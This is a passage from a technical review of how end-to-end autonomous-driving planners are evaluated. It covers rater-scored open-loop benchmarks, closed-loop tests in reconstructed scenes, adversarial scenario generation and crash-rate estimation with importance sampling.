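The rater score improves on displacement error because it accepts up to three ways to drive and uses people's judgments of which is best. Across 19 entries to Waymo's 2025 competition, the two measures were only weakly related. WayNet had among the smallest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most of the others.

But the raters never see the tested system's plan. The software scores the plan by its distance from trajectories they did see, so at high speed a plan that passes 1.5 metres to the side of the best one can get full marks even if a cyclist is riding there. NAVSIM would detect the collision if the cyclist is labelled. Xu and colleagues chose not to rely on such checks because many of their rare hazards, such as a flock of birds, are hard to label as boxes.

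The minimum score of 4 also makes serious failures hard to see in the average. In one of the paper's examples, a system turns right where every rated trajectory turns left, and it still gets 4 points. If a system fails completely on one scene in 100 and scores 8 on the rest, the failure lowers its average by 0.04.

Scores in the competition's detailed results ranged from 7.54 for Swin-Trajectory, a small network with three cameras, to 7.99 for Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model. Poutine still had the highest score listed in Yang and colleagues' survey of July 2026, ahead of Fast-dDrive at 7.82 and NoRD at 7.71. Poutine's training used the rater score as the reward. Xu and colleagues cite this as evidence that reinforcement learning works when the reward matches the test, but part of Poutine's lead may therefore reflect skill at matching rated trajectories. They also found that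 the score rises when a model gets more cameras or training on rare scenes, which is reassuring, but they didn't compare the score with closed-loop driving.

By the chosen critical moment, the recorded car has already begun to respond, so its recent motion can contain the start of the correct manoeuvre, such as braking. A system might therefore score well by continuing this motion without detecting the hazard, much as the network without cameras scored well on nuScenes. Testing a network that receives only the car's motion would show how much of the score comes from continuing that motion.

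Xu and colleagues used an open-loop test because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive. The tested system therefore starts each scene at a speed and position that Waymo's driver or software had chosen. A system that would have approached the fallen scooter 20 km/h faster is not penalized. The test also doesn't show what happens after a late response, when the system might brake harder, swerve into another lane or freeze. Seeing those outcomes requires a simulation that continues from the system's own decisions, such as the closed-loop tests researchers now run in photorealistic reconstructions of recorded drives.

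## Adding hazards to photorealistic reconstructions of real drives

A reconstruction turns one recorded drive into a scene that a simulated car can drive through on a different path. Testers can put a stopped car in the lane and check whether an end-to-end system brakes in time. This combines the real streets of NAVSIM with the closed-loop testing of CARLA, but the camera images are rendered rather than recorded, so rendering errors might cause a crash.

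### How a recording becomes a scene

A recording car photographs each building and parked vehicle from many positions. Reconstruction software searches for a three-dimensional scene that would reproduce all of those photographs. One method, the neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a network to give the colour and density of any point in space. Gaussian splatting, which also produced navhard's prepared views, stores the scene as soft-edged blobs instead. Both compute a pixel by following a line of sight into the scene and blending what it meets:

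pixel colour = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point or blob, counting from the camera, and αᵢ is its opacity. If a red blob with opacity 0.8 lies in front of solid grey road, the pixel is 80% red and 20% grey. The software adjusts the scene until the computed pixels match the recorded ones. It can then compute an image from a camera position that the recording car never occupied.

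The software also stores each moving vehicle separately from the street. Testers can therefore stop a car that kept driving in the recording, shift one into the ego vehicle's lane, or delete one, and the change appears in every camera's view.

Rendered images get worse as the viewpoint moves away from the recorded path. *UniSim* (2023) explains that a single recording offers few viewpoints, often along a straight line. If the car recorded the delivery truck only from behind, the software has to infer what the truck's sides look like.

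### AlpaSim

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, works this way. According to NVIDIA, it uses separate programs for rendering, driving, control, physics and traffic, and it launched with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. At each step, the renderer draws what the ego vehicle's cameras would capture from its current position, and the driving system plans from these images. A controller and a vehicle model then carry out the plan, as in nuPlan, and the renderer draws the next images from the new position.

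According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim detects collisions and road departures from the scene's geometry and map. A blurred image can therefore mislead the driving system, but it doesn't directly affect the scoring.

Scoring can still go wrong for other reasons. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the page for a competition in AlpaSim, reports a fault that falsely failed cars for leaving a permitted corridor. The organisers corrected it in October and rescored the entries. The competition also uses log replay for the other road users, as *Argus* (2026) notes, so its traffic isn't interactive despite AlpaSim's realistic images.

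### NeuroNCAP's collision courses

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier NeRF-based simulator to build tests modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests how well new cars avoid crashes. It took 14 nuScenes recordings, removed all moving road users and put one vehicle back in, on a collision course about four seconds from impact. That vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, drifts into it from the opposite direction, or crosses from the side. Each scenario ran 100 times with small random changes.

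A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise,

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction)

A car that would have hit the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes to 5 m/s scores 2. These are the collision rates for two camera-based systems, with and without a separate step that moves the planned positions away from detected obstacles:

| System | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average score |
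|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 88% | 98% | 80% | 0.73 |
| VAD, network alone | 96% | 100% | 82% | 0.66 |
| UniAD with avoidance step | 35% | 92% | 79% | 1.84 |
| VAD with avoidance step | 29% | 74% | 50% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 10% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

The braking rule keeps a constant speed and brakes when UniAD or VAD detects something less than two seconds ahead. With the same rendered images, the rule hit the stationary car in at most 10% of the runs, while UniAD and VAD hit it in about 90%. The networks had therefore detected the car, but their planners failed to avoid it.

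The frontal scenarios don't allow such a comparison, because braking can't prevent those collisions and the rule doesn't steer. The avoidance step also adjusts each planned position separately, and in some runs it steered the ego vehicle into the other car and sped it up just before impact.

### The same drive with and without a stopped car

UniAD and VAD date from 2023, and newer systems might have learned to brake. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning before generating a trajectory. The model drove each reconstruction twice in AlpaSim, first unedited and then with a reconstructed vehicle standing 40 metres ahead in its lane. Both runs finished in 24 of the 27 candidate scenes.

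Adding the car raised the number of drives with a frontal collision from 6 to 19 out of 24, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% interval 33.3 to 75.0). Of the 18 drives without a frontal collision before the car was added, 13 had one afterwards. The size of the increase implies that the six drives that already had a frontal collision all had one again.

The paired design matters because the collision rate was already high without the stopped car, with six frontal collisions in 24 ordinary drives. Readers of an unpaired test would have attributed all 19 collisions to the stopped car.

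Alpamayo 1.5 generates its plans partly at random, so two runs of the same scene can end differently. Cercola and colleagues therefore reran the unedited drives as a control. The collision rate showed no comparable change, and the interval for the difference included zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13 new collisions.

The system also had time to stop. When the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres away, the car needed to brake at only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², which is gentle. Those figures imply speeds of at most about 30 km/h.

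Pairing cancels image flaws that both runs share, but not flaws in the added car, which stands where the recording never showed one. A stricter test in 38 other scenes used the car already driving ahead of the ego vehicle. In the control run that car drove on as recorded, and in the other run it stopped at a place it had passed through in the recording. The ego vehicle never hit the car in the control runs, but did in 16 of the 38 runs where the car stopped. In 24 of the scenes, only braking could have avoided contact. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s in those scenes compared with its control runs, but still hit the car in 13 of them.

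This makes a badly inserted car an unlikely explanation. Rendering could still be a problem, because the ego vehicle may come closer to the stopped car than the recording car ever did, and Ljungbergh and colleagues saw artefacts on very close objects.

### Did the system see the car?

Cercola and colleagues argue that Alpamayo 1.5 detects the obstacle but hardly uses this information in its plan. Much of their evidence comes from matched CARLA scenes, made with Fail2Drive's software, that differ only in whether an obstacle is present. A simple classifier using the network's internal image data identified whether the obstacle was there almost without error, yet 58% of the planned trajectories ran into it.

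They then removed one input at a time on recorded drives. Removing the car's past motion changed the distance the system planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. Cheng and colleagues found a similar dependence on past motion in nuPlan. This dependence rarely shows up in recordings, because human drivers seldom approach a stopped car fast enough to need hard braking.

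Finally, they tested whether the network could brake at all. Without changing its weights, they added a penalty during trajectory generation for going past a safe stopping point. Collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to 0, so the network can produce the right trajectory. But this isn't a working safety feature, because the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and kept the penalty on throughout.

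The claim that the system perceives the hazard is weaker for cars in AlpaSim than the paper's title suggests. A classifier trained on CARLA images failed on AlpaSim images. After retraining, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. The second distinction matters because a system that detects a car ahead but treats it as moving has missed the hazard.

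The model's written reasoning fits this reading. In CARLA, with a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and in line with the lane, only 10% of the explanations called for a stop. Turning the vehicle sideways raised this to 99% but changed the planned distance by 0.41 metres. This small change is weak evidence for Cercola and colleagues' view, although they treat it as support, because at 8 metres most plans already had the car braking nearly to a stop and there was often too little room to do better.

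### Hazards in real camera images

Testers can avoid most of the rendering problem by leaving the recorded images unchanged except for the added hazard. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) placed a pedestrian or a stationary car where the ego vehicle would arrive within 0.5 to 2 seconds. It changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, and an ordinary object detector found the object in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

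All six tested systems reacted too weakly. Alpamayo 1.5 did best with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but even then 62% of its plans were unsafe. Its reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, which supports Cercola and colleagues' account. When the hazard was a stationary car, its reasoning described the car as stationary in only a third of cases. The system seems to have separate problems with recognising that a car has stopped and with braking hard enough once it has recognised a hazard.

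Another test used only real images. Theodoridis and colleagues chose 308 scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead, and set the speed input of ReCogDrive, which takes a single image, to a value that would cause a collision. Only 6.8% of its plans were safe. Brief training on edited scenes raised this to 54.2%, so at least about half of these situations were avoidable. Because no renderer was involved, this is the best evidence that such failures are real. But the test is open-loop, so it can't show whether a later plan would have prevented a collision.

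Theodoridis and colleagues also compared versions of ReCogDrive from successive stages of training and found that its response to a blocked lane got worse as its NAVSIM score improved. The score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. In tests at low speeds with a stationary car two seconds ahead, the share of plans made safe by its reaction to the car fell from 10.4% to 4.9% and then 3.3%.

### Training on collision courses

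If systems don't brake because their recordings contain almost no emergencies, adding emergencies should help. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) adds them to 53 ordinary nuScenes drives. The software picks a vehicle that the cameras recorded from suitable angles and a point that the human driver reaches 5 to 15 seconds into the drive. A path-finding algorithm steers the vehicle to that point so that it arrives at the same time as the ego vehicle. The software then computes a safe response, either a swerve or a stop, which serves as the correct answer in training.

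Of 1,060 attempts, 979 gave a feasible collision course. The team rendered 259 of these and kept 188 after automatic checks and visual inspection. They trained UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 of them, mixed with 100 ordinary scenes, and tested both on NeuroNCAP:

| System | Frontal | Stationary | Side | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD before | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD after | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
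| SparseDrive before | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive after | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive chooses among template trajectories, and the team added nine from the safe responses. The extra templates alone made it slightly worse, with collisions in 57.0% of runs, so the improvement came from training.

Training cut UniAD's average distance from the correct path on new collision courses from 16.8 to 2.0 metres but barely improved its performance in closed loop. SparseDrive's distance from the path grew while its collisions nearly halved, so distance from a reference path again predicted crashes poorly.

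Rendering flaws probably don't explain SparseDrive's gain. NeuroNCAP uses a different renderer from the one that made the training scenes, and SparseDrive detected the other car about as often before training (93.5%) as afterwards (96.7%).

The size of the gain is less certain. The team reported the version from after the second of five training rounds, when performance peaked. If they judged the peak on NeuroNCAP, the result somewhat overstates the gain. They also don't report results for SparseDrive trained equally long on ordinary scenes alone. The training also raised SparseDrive's three-second error on ordinary nuScenes driving from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

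Collision rates from different papers aren't comparable either. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a 28.0% collision rate on NeuroNCAP for SparseDrive before any extra training, which is almost the same rate Theocharous and colleagues measured after extra training. Training on its generated scenes lowered the rate to 12.2%. Both papers found large improvements, but they must have measured their starting rates under different settings.

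### NavSafe-∞ and a wider range of events

NavSafe-∞, released in September 2026, includes hazards other than cars on a collision course. It has 280 scenarios of 28 kinds, built from real driving logs. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each scenario begins with two seconds of the recorded drive, and then the tested system takes over among partly reactive traffic. The score is the share of the task completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions.

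*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 20 learned systems succeeded in 62% of the cases and a rule-based planner in 81%, so most of the scenarios are solvable. The gap doesn't show that rules beat learning at the same job, because a rule-based planner normally needs a map and a list of road users, while *Argus* states that the learned systems get neither, only camera images. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the version of ReCogDrive trained only by imitation succeeded in 29.4%.

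### Failing a turn without any hazard

Gao and colleagues found that leading systems fail in reconstructed scenes at something much simpler. LaWanle, their benchmark, consists of 269 turns at junctions, taken from AlpaSim and two similar simulators, Odyssey and HUGSIM. A system fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, stalls, misses the turn or never reaches the junction. The table shows the share of turns passed:

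| System | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

DrivoR scores within a point of the human driver on NAVSIM but passes only about one turn in eight in AlpaSim. On NAVSIM's turns, the four systems that Gao and colleagues checked produced acceptable plans 86% to 95% of the time. Those plans all start from positions that a human driver reached, unlike the plans in closed loop.

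Small heading errors inside the junction caused many of the failures. Gao and colleagues selected turns that a system normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry. The systems then failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, depending on the system, but only when the rotation was to one side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. In 71 failed turns, they corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, usually less than 2 degrees. The systems then passed 36 of these turns, compared with 3 when corrections of the same size were made in a random direction.

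Gao and colleagues tested rendering artefacts, late turn commands and infrequent replanning as possible causes, and found that none of them accounted for the failures. Four of the systems also passed 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches in Odyssey, so they could evidently use its images.

The five systems with a "home" simulator, one on which their developers had trained them or reported results, still did worse in unfamiliar simulators, passing 64% of the turns at home and 36% elsewhere. One of the five is Gao and colleagues' own. Cameras, route information and controllers differ between the simulators, and replacing Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's halved the number of turns that this system passed. A low pass rate in an unfamiliar simulator therefore reflects both the system and how it is connected to the simulator.

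Gao and colleagues built that system from openpilot's lane-keeping model, which wasn't designed for turns at junctions. Training on recorded drives raised its pass rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. Adding DAgger, with the software labelling how to return to the human driver's path, raised it to 76%. Its pass rates in Odyssey and HUGSIM also rose, although it hadn't trained in either.

They then tried to fix the remaining failures by pushing the car off its line at junctions and training it to return. In a test with pushes, the system recovered in 23 of 27 turns, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But it passed no more turns than that version when it wasn't pushed, and it passed fewer in HUGSIM.

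## Generating scenarios that make a planner fail

In the tests described so far, people or fixed rules chose the hazards. interPlan used hand-placed wrecks and jaywalkers, and the CriticalScenes software aimed one vehicle at a point on the human driver's path. A search program instead tries many versions of a scene, keeps the ones in which the tested planner comes closest to crashing, and makes those more dangerous. It can find failures that no designer thought of, but it can also produce unavoidable crashes. Because the search favors dangerous scenes, the share that end in a crash does not estimate the planner's crash rate in ordinary traffic.

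### From a harmless cut-in to a crash

A search needs a scene that a few numbers can describe. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front of the ego vehicle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe it with two numbers: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the cut-in begins. The search then repeats these steps:

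1. Choose a gap and a speed difference, starting for example from a recorded cut-in.
2. Simulate the scene with the tested planner driving the ego vehicle.
3. Measure how close the planner came to a crash, for instance by the smallest distance between the cars.
4. Change the numbers, or the other car's whole path, in a way that should reduce that distance.
5. Reject versions that are physically impossible or that human drivers practically never produce.

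Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, combine danger and plausibility in one objective, which the search tries to make as large as possible:

score(x) = P(crash | x) × P(x)

Here x is the other car's behaviour and P(x) is how likely a human driver is to behave that way. A planner that always responds in the same way either crashes or doesn't, so the first factor can't tell the search which of two near misses was nearer. Searches therefore often use distance instead. Taking logarithms and replacing the crash term with distance gives a version like this:

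score(x) = −d(x) + λ × ln P(x)

The smallest distance d is in metres, and λ sets how much plausibility counts.

Suppose λ is 2 and the planner brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The other car cuts in g metres ahead, driving v m/s slower. The distance left after braking is g − 0.5v − v²/6, and the braking needed to avoid a crash is v² / (2(g − 0.5v)). The plausibility values below are invented.

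| Cut-in | P(x) | Distance left | Score | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead, 4 m/s slower | 0.05 | 15.3 m | −21.3 | 0.4 m/s² |
| 12 m ahead, 5 m/s slower | 0.01 | 5.3 m | −14.5 | 1.3 m/s² |
| 8 m ahead, 6 m/s slower | 0.002 | 0 (crash) | −12.4 | 3.6 m/s² |
| 4 m ahead, 7 m/s slower | 0.00005 | 0 (crash) | −19.8 | 49 m/s² |

The search starts from the harmless cut-in in the first row and ends at the third, which has the highest score. That crash is informative because a planner that braked slightly harder would have avoided it. Without the plausibility term, the fourth cut-in would score as high as the third, although no car can brake at 49 m/s².

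Methods differ mainly in how they carry out step 4. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists searches over speeds and positions, searches over the internal variables of a learned traffic model, and gradient methods. A gradient method uses a simple model of a car's motion to calculate which small change in path would bring the two cars closer.

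### The first attack methods and SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared several early methods in CARLA. Learning-to-Collide searches for a starting position and heading from which a cyclist will get in the ego vehicle's way. AdvSim alters the existing paths of surrounding vehicles, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization adds explicit constraints to keep the scenes sensible. Together with a rule-based generator, these methods produced 3,140 scenes of eight types, such as lane changes and unprotected left turns. The team kept the 2,352 scenes in which at least two of four simple agents trained by reinforcement learning crashed.

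The same four agents were then tested on the generated scenes. On an overall score from 0 to 1, the TD3 agent fell from 0.83 on ordinary scenes to 0.52 on the generated ones, and the PPO agent fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of this drop was guaranteed, because the scenes had been selected based on these agents' crashes. Test14-hard has the same problem with PDM-Closed.

Xu and colleagues also report a trade-off between driving well in ordinary scenes and in dangerous ones, but their results from four agents don't establish it. Their best evidence is SAC, which had the highest score in ordinary scenes and the lowest in the generated ones. But DDPG, by far the worst agent in ordinary scenes, scored almost as low as SAC in the generated ones.

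### Training a planner against its own traffic model

*World Models as Adversaries*, published in July 2026, uses generated attacks for training as well as testing. It starts from Plan-R1, a learned planner whose built-in traffic model works like SMART.

The team first froze the planner and turned the traffic model into an adversary, adding an input that marks each road user as ordinary or as an attacker. In every scene, the software first runs ordinary traffic and shortlists up to five road users that could plausibly threaten the ego vehicle. It then makes one of them an attacker, and adds a second only if it predicts that the pair will degrade the planner's performance more than the first would alone.

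With two attackers, the training has to work out which of them caused the harm. The software reruns the scene with one attacker switched back to ordinary behaviour:

attacker's credit = planner's result without this attacker − planner's result with all attackers

If the planner scores 0.6 against cars A and B, 0.9 without A and 0.7 without B, then A gets a credit of 0.3 for lowering the score and B gets 0.1. Each attacking car also gets a share of their joint effect, because two cars can box in the ego vehicle when neither could alone.

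In the second stage, the team froze the adversary and trained the planner against it. The training puts extra weight on the attack that hurt the planner's performance most, and it penalises the planner for getting worse in normal traffic. Without this penalty, the score on randomly chosen nuPlan scenes was 88.6 instead of 90.7.

| Test | Plan-R1, before | After training | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
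| Test14-hard, log replay | 77.5 | 80.1 | 65.1 |
| Test14-hard, reactive traffic | 77.2 | 78.5 | 75.2 |
| Random nuPlan scenes, reactive traffic | 90.0 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| InterPlan10 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 41.8 |
| InterPlan-LongTail | 34.9 | 40.7 | 45.9 |

The planner improved most on the two sets of rare scenes. InterPlan10 is probably the familiar set of 80 scenes, since PDM-Closed's score of 41.8 matches what other teams measured there. It is less certain that the adversary caused the gains. The paper uses extra training without an adversary as a control, but the two nuPlan scores reported for it are identical to those of the original Plan-R1, so the control may not have been a separate training run.

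InterPlan-LongTail, the team's own test, combines ten base scenes with eight templates. In all 80 scenes, at least one pedestrian steps into the road. To keep the scenes recoverable, the team left out traffic cones, stopped vehicles and roadblocks, which can leave no way through, and no pedestrian starts moving until the simulation is running. These restrictions remove some impossible scenes, but nobody has shown that a good driver could complete the rest. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023, had the highest score in the comparison, 45.9, so the learned planner was worse at yielding to jaywalkers even after training.

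The 80 scenes are also less varied than their number suggests. Three templates, which account for 30 of the scenes, differ only in how assertively the surrounding traffic behaves, and Plan-R1 scored exactly 33.30 on each. These 30 scenes may provide little more variety than ten would.

The team also used the adversary as test traffic for seven planners on Test14-hard. Their average score fell from 70.2 with the ordinary traffic model to 67.5 with the adversary. Most of the loss came from slower progress and shorter times to collision. The collision term fell by only 0.4 points on average, and it rose for PDM-Closed and PlanTF. The adversary therefore hindered the planners much more than it made them crash. One likely reason is that a feasibility check returned the simulated traffic to ordinary behaviour for about half of its proposed movements.

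### Narrowing a gap until the car should stop

A search finds individual failures but doesn't show how far they are from scenes the planner handles well. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) change one factor in small steps and record where the driving changes. Their main example uses the CARLA simulator and many of the systems from Fail2Drive. Two parked cars stand on either side of the road, and the free width between them shrinks over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers count a gap as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, which leaves room for mirrors and a safety margin.

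Each system drives every width three times. Commitment is the share of runs in which it tries to pass, and competence is the share in which it passes without touching anything. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to each:

P(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w − w*)))

Here w is the width of the gap and β is the steepness of the curve. The boundary w* is the width at which the system tries, or succeeds, half the time.

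TFv6, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, started trying gaps at 2.82 metres and succeeding at 2.84, so it seldom entered a gap that it couldn't get through, although it also refused some that were passable. SimLingo tried every gap, including the fully closed one, but passed cleanly only from 3.38 metres.

This table covers the four widths that count as blocked, where the right decision is to stop. The last column also includes other tests.

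| System | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score, blocked widths | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

SimLingo has the highest driving score on the blocked widths, although it hit the parked cars in all 12 runs. CARLA's driving score penalizes hitting one vehicle less than leaving most of the route undriven. A car that correctly stops 39% of the way along the route scores at most 39, while one that hits one parked vehicle and finishes the route scores 60. Hitting both parked vehicles lowers the score to 36, which may explain why BridgeDrive didn't benefit in the same way.

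Decision accuracy is the average of the rate of clean passes where the way is open and the rate of stops where it is closed. A system that always stops gets 0.5, and so does one that passes cleanly through every open gap but never stops. The values in the table also cover left turns across oncoming traffic, where the researchers varied the time between oncoming cars. In the 29 runs per system where that time was too short to cross safely, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times and BridgeDrive three times. None of the other learned systems waited, including TransFuser++, which had stopped at every blocked gap, so a system that has learned to stop for a closed lane may not have learned to wait for a moving car.

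Three runs per width are too few to locate a boundary precisely, and CARLA isn't fully repeatable. Two runs of the same scene with the same settings scored 53.7 and 32.2. The cutoff between open and blocked is also partly a convention, since a 2.07-metre gap counts as blocked even though it is wider than the car. When Bulat and colleagues tried other cutoffs, the middle-ranked systems changed order, but the expert and TFv6 still ranked highest and SimLingo and BridgeDrive lowest.

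### From crashes in a search to crashes per mile

If a planner crashes in 600 of 1,000 searched scenes, the 60% mostly reflects how good the search is. A better search would raise the figure without any change in the planner. To estimate a rate for real traffic, the testers have to correct for how much more often their test produced each kind of scene. The method for this is importance sampling:

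crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × crash(xᵢ)

P is the probability of scene xᵢ in real traffic, and q is its probability in the test. The last factor is 1 if the planner crashed and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose one in 10,000 real cut-ins is hard, and testers make half of their simulated cut-ins hard. In 1,000 runs, the planner crashes in 100 of the 500 hard cut-ins and in none of the ordinary ones, so the raw crash rate is 10%. Each hard run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated real rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. Without importance sampling, the testers would need about 5 million simulated cut-ins to see 100 crashes.

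The estimate is accurate only if the traffic model behind P is accurate. If 1 in 1,000 real cut-ins is hard, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that P assumes, the estimate is ten times too low. The test must also cover every kind of scene in which the planner might crash. An ordinary cut-in has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among the 500 ordinary runs would raise the estimate about a hundredfold, from 0.00002 to 0.002. Testers who concentrate on the wrong scenes can easily miss that crash and judge the planner far too safe. *SafeBench* (Xu et al.) warns that classical importance sampling can consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems.

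Finally, the testers must know both probabilities. In a scene with many steps, the weight is the product of P/q over all steps. This calculation assumes that what drivers do next depends only on the current situation. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) traces this assumption to work by Feng and colleagues from 2021 and 2023. A search that only keeps the worst scene it finds has no q to divide by, so testers cannot convert its crashes into a rate.

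Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole calculation for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They simulated the streets of a University of Michigan test site. The simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and the team tuned these errors until the simulated crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, was close to the rate of 3.00 in Michigan's records.

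At each dangerous moment, the software identifies the car that poses the greatest threat. It multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre will lead to a crash, then makes that car's high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. All other cars behave normally. After about 3,500 laps, and after correcting for the extra danger, the estimated crash rate for Autoware was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or about one crash every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate.

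*TeraSim* (2025) reported an earlier estimate from the same simulation platform of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware. It used a human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles, which made Autoware's crash rate about 2,000 times that of a human driver. More than half of the difference between the two ratios comes from the change in the human crash rate. Autoware crashed far more often than people do in both simulations, but the ratio could easily be off by a factor of two.

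Another limitation is that the software judges which manoeuvres are dangerous using a model of a human driver instead of the tested system, so it does not target situations that are easy for people but hard for Autoware. One such situation still occurred during the laps, when another car encroached slightly at a small roundabout and Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. Autoware also received the true positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes that poor perception would cause.

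### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An unconstrained search for planner failures will soon produce scenes in which another car swerves into the ego vehicle at the last moment. Cui and colleagues argue that such scenes are useless for judging a planner's decisions. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the field's central challenge as exposing failures while keeping scenarios plausible.

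One reply is to check that a way out exists. Some generators compute a path on which the ego vehicle would have avoided the crash, much as CriticalScenes did to get its training answers. SaFeR uses a network that estimates whether the ego vehicle could still escape, and it steers the attacking car away from moves that would make a crash inevitable. Cui and colleagues tested the scenes twice. In the first test the ego vehicle repeated its recorded drive and couldn't react, and in the second Diffusion Planner drove it. These are the results on Waymo recordings:

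| Generator | Crashes, ego vehicle replayed | Scenes solved by Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 92% | 32% |
| SaFeR without the escape check | 83% | 53% |
| SaFeR | 76% | 87% |

The escape check made many more scenes solvable and only slightly less dangerous. Cui and colleagues also conclude that most of ADV-BMT's crashes were unavoidable, but a planner's failure doesn't prove that a scene is unsolvable. Diffusion Planner also fails in scenes that other planners handle. Similarly, Bulat and colleagues' rule-based expert hit a vending machine at the edge of the lane in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres of road were always free and HiP-AD got past cleanly 20 times. A high solution rate also has a drawback, because a scene set that Diffusion Planner solves 87% of the time leaves little room to show what a better planner can do.

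Generators can also limit what the attacker may do. Every half second, SaFeR's attacker chooses from the 20 movements, out of 3,969, that a traffic model ranks as most likely. Reducing the choice to ten cuts the crash rate in the replay test from 76% to 20%. Increasing it to 50 raises the crash rate slightly but makes the attackers' speeds much less like those of real cars. In *World Models as Adversaries*, forcing a second attacker into every scene involved a similar tradeoff, lowering Plan-R1's score by another 2 points but moving the traffic about 50% further from the recorded paths.

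Such limits keep each movement plausible, but not necessarily the whole sequence. If an attacker picks a movement with a 5% probability four times in a row, those two seconds have a probability of about six in a million. The scene can still reveal a real weakness, but it may be so rare that fixing the weakness would prevent hardly any crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers, so the generated crashes resemble those that people cause.

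A third standard is what human drivers can do. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and measured how hard the drivers behind had braked. They calculated the braking that each test case would require and excluded any case that needed harder braking than the recorded drivers had managed. In the most difficult group that remained, only the hardest 1% of recorded braking would be enough. This limit probably also excludes some avoidable cases, since few of those drivers needed to brake as hard as their cars allowed.

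Autoware avoided a crash in all 36 cut-ins that the team selected this way. But it failed eight of the 14 driving skills in the full test, and it hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of the runs. The team had excluded unavoidable cases there too, so these failures are hard to attribute to the test.

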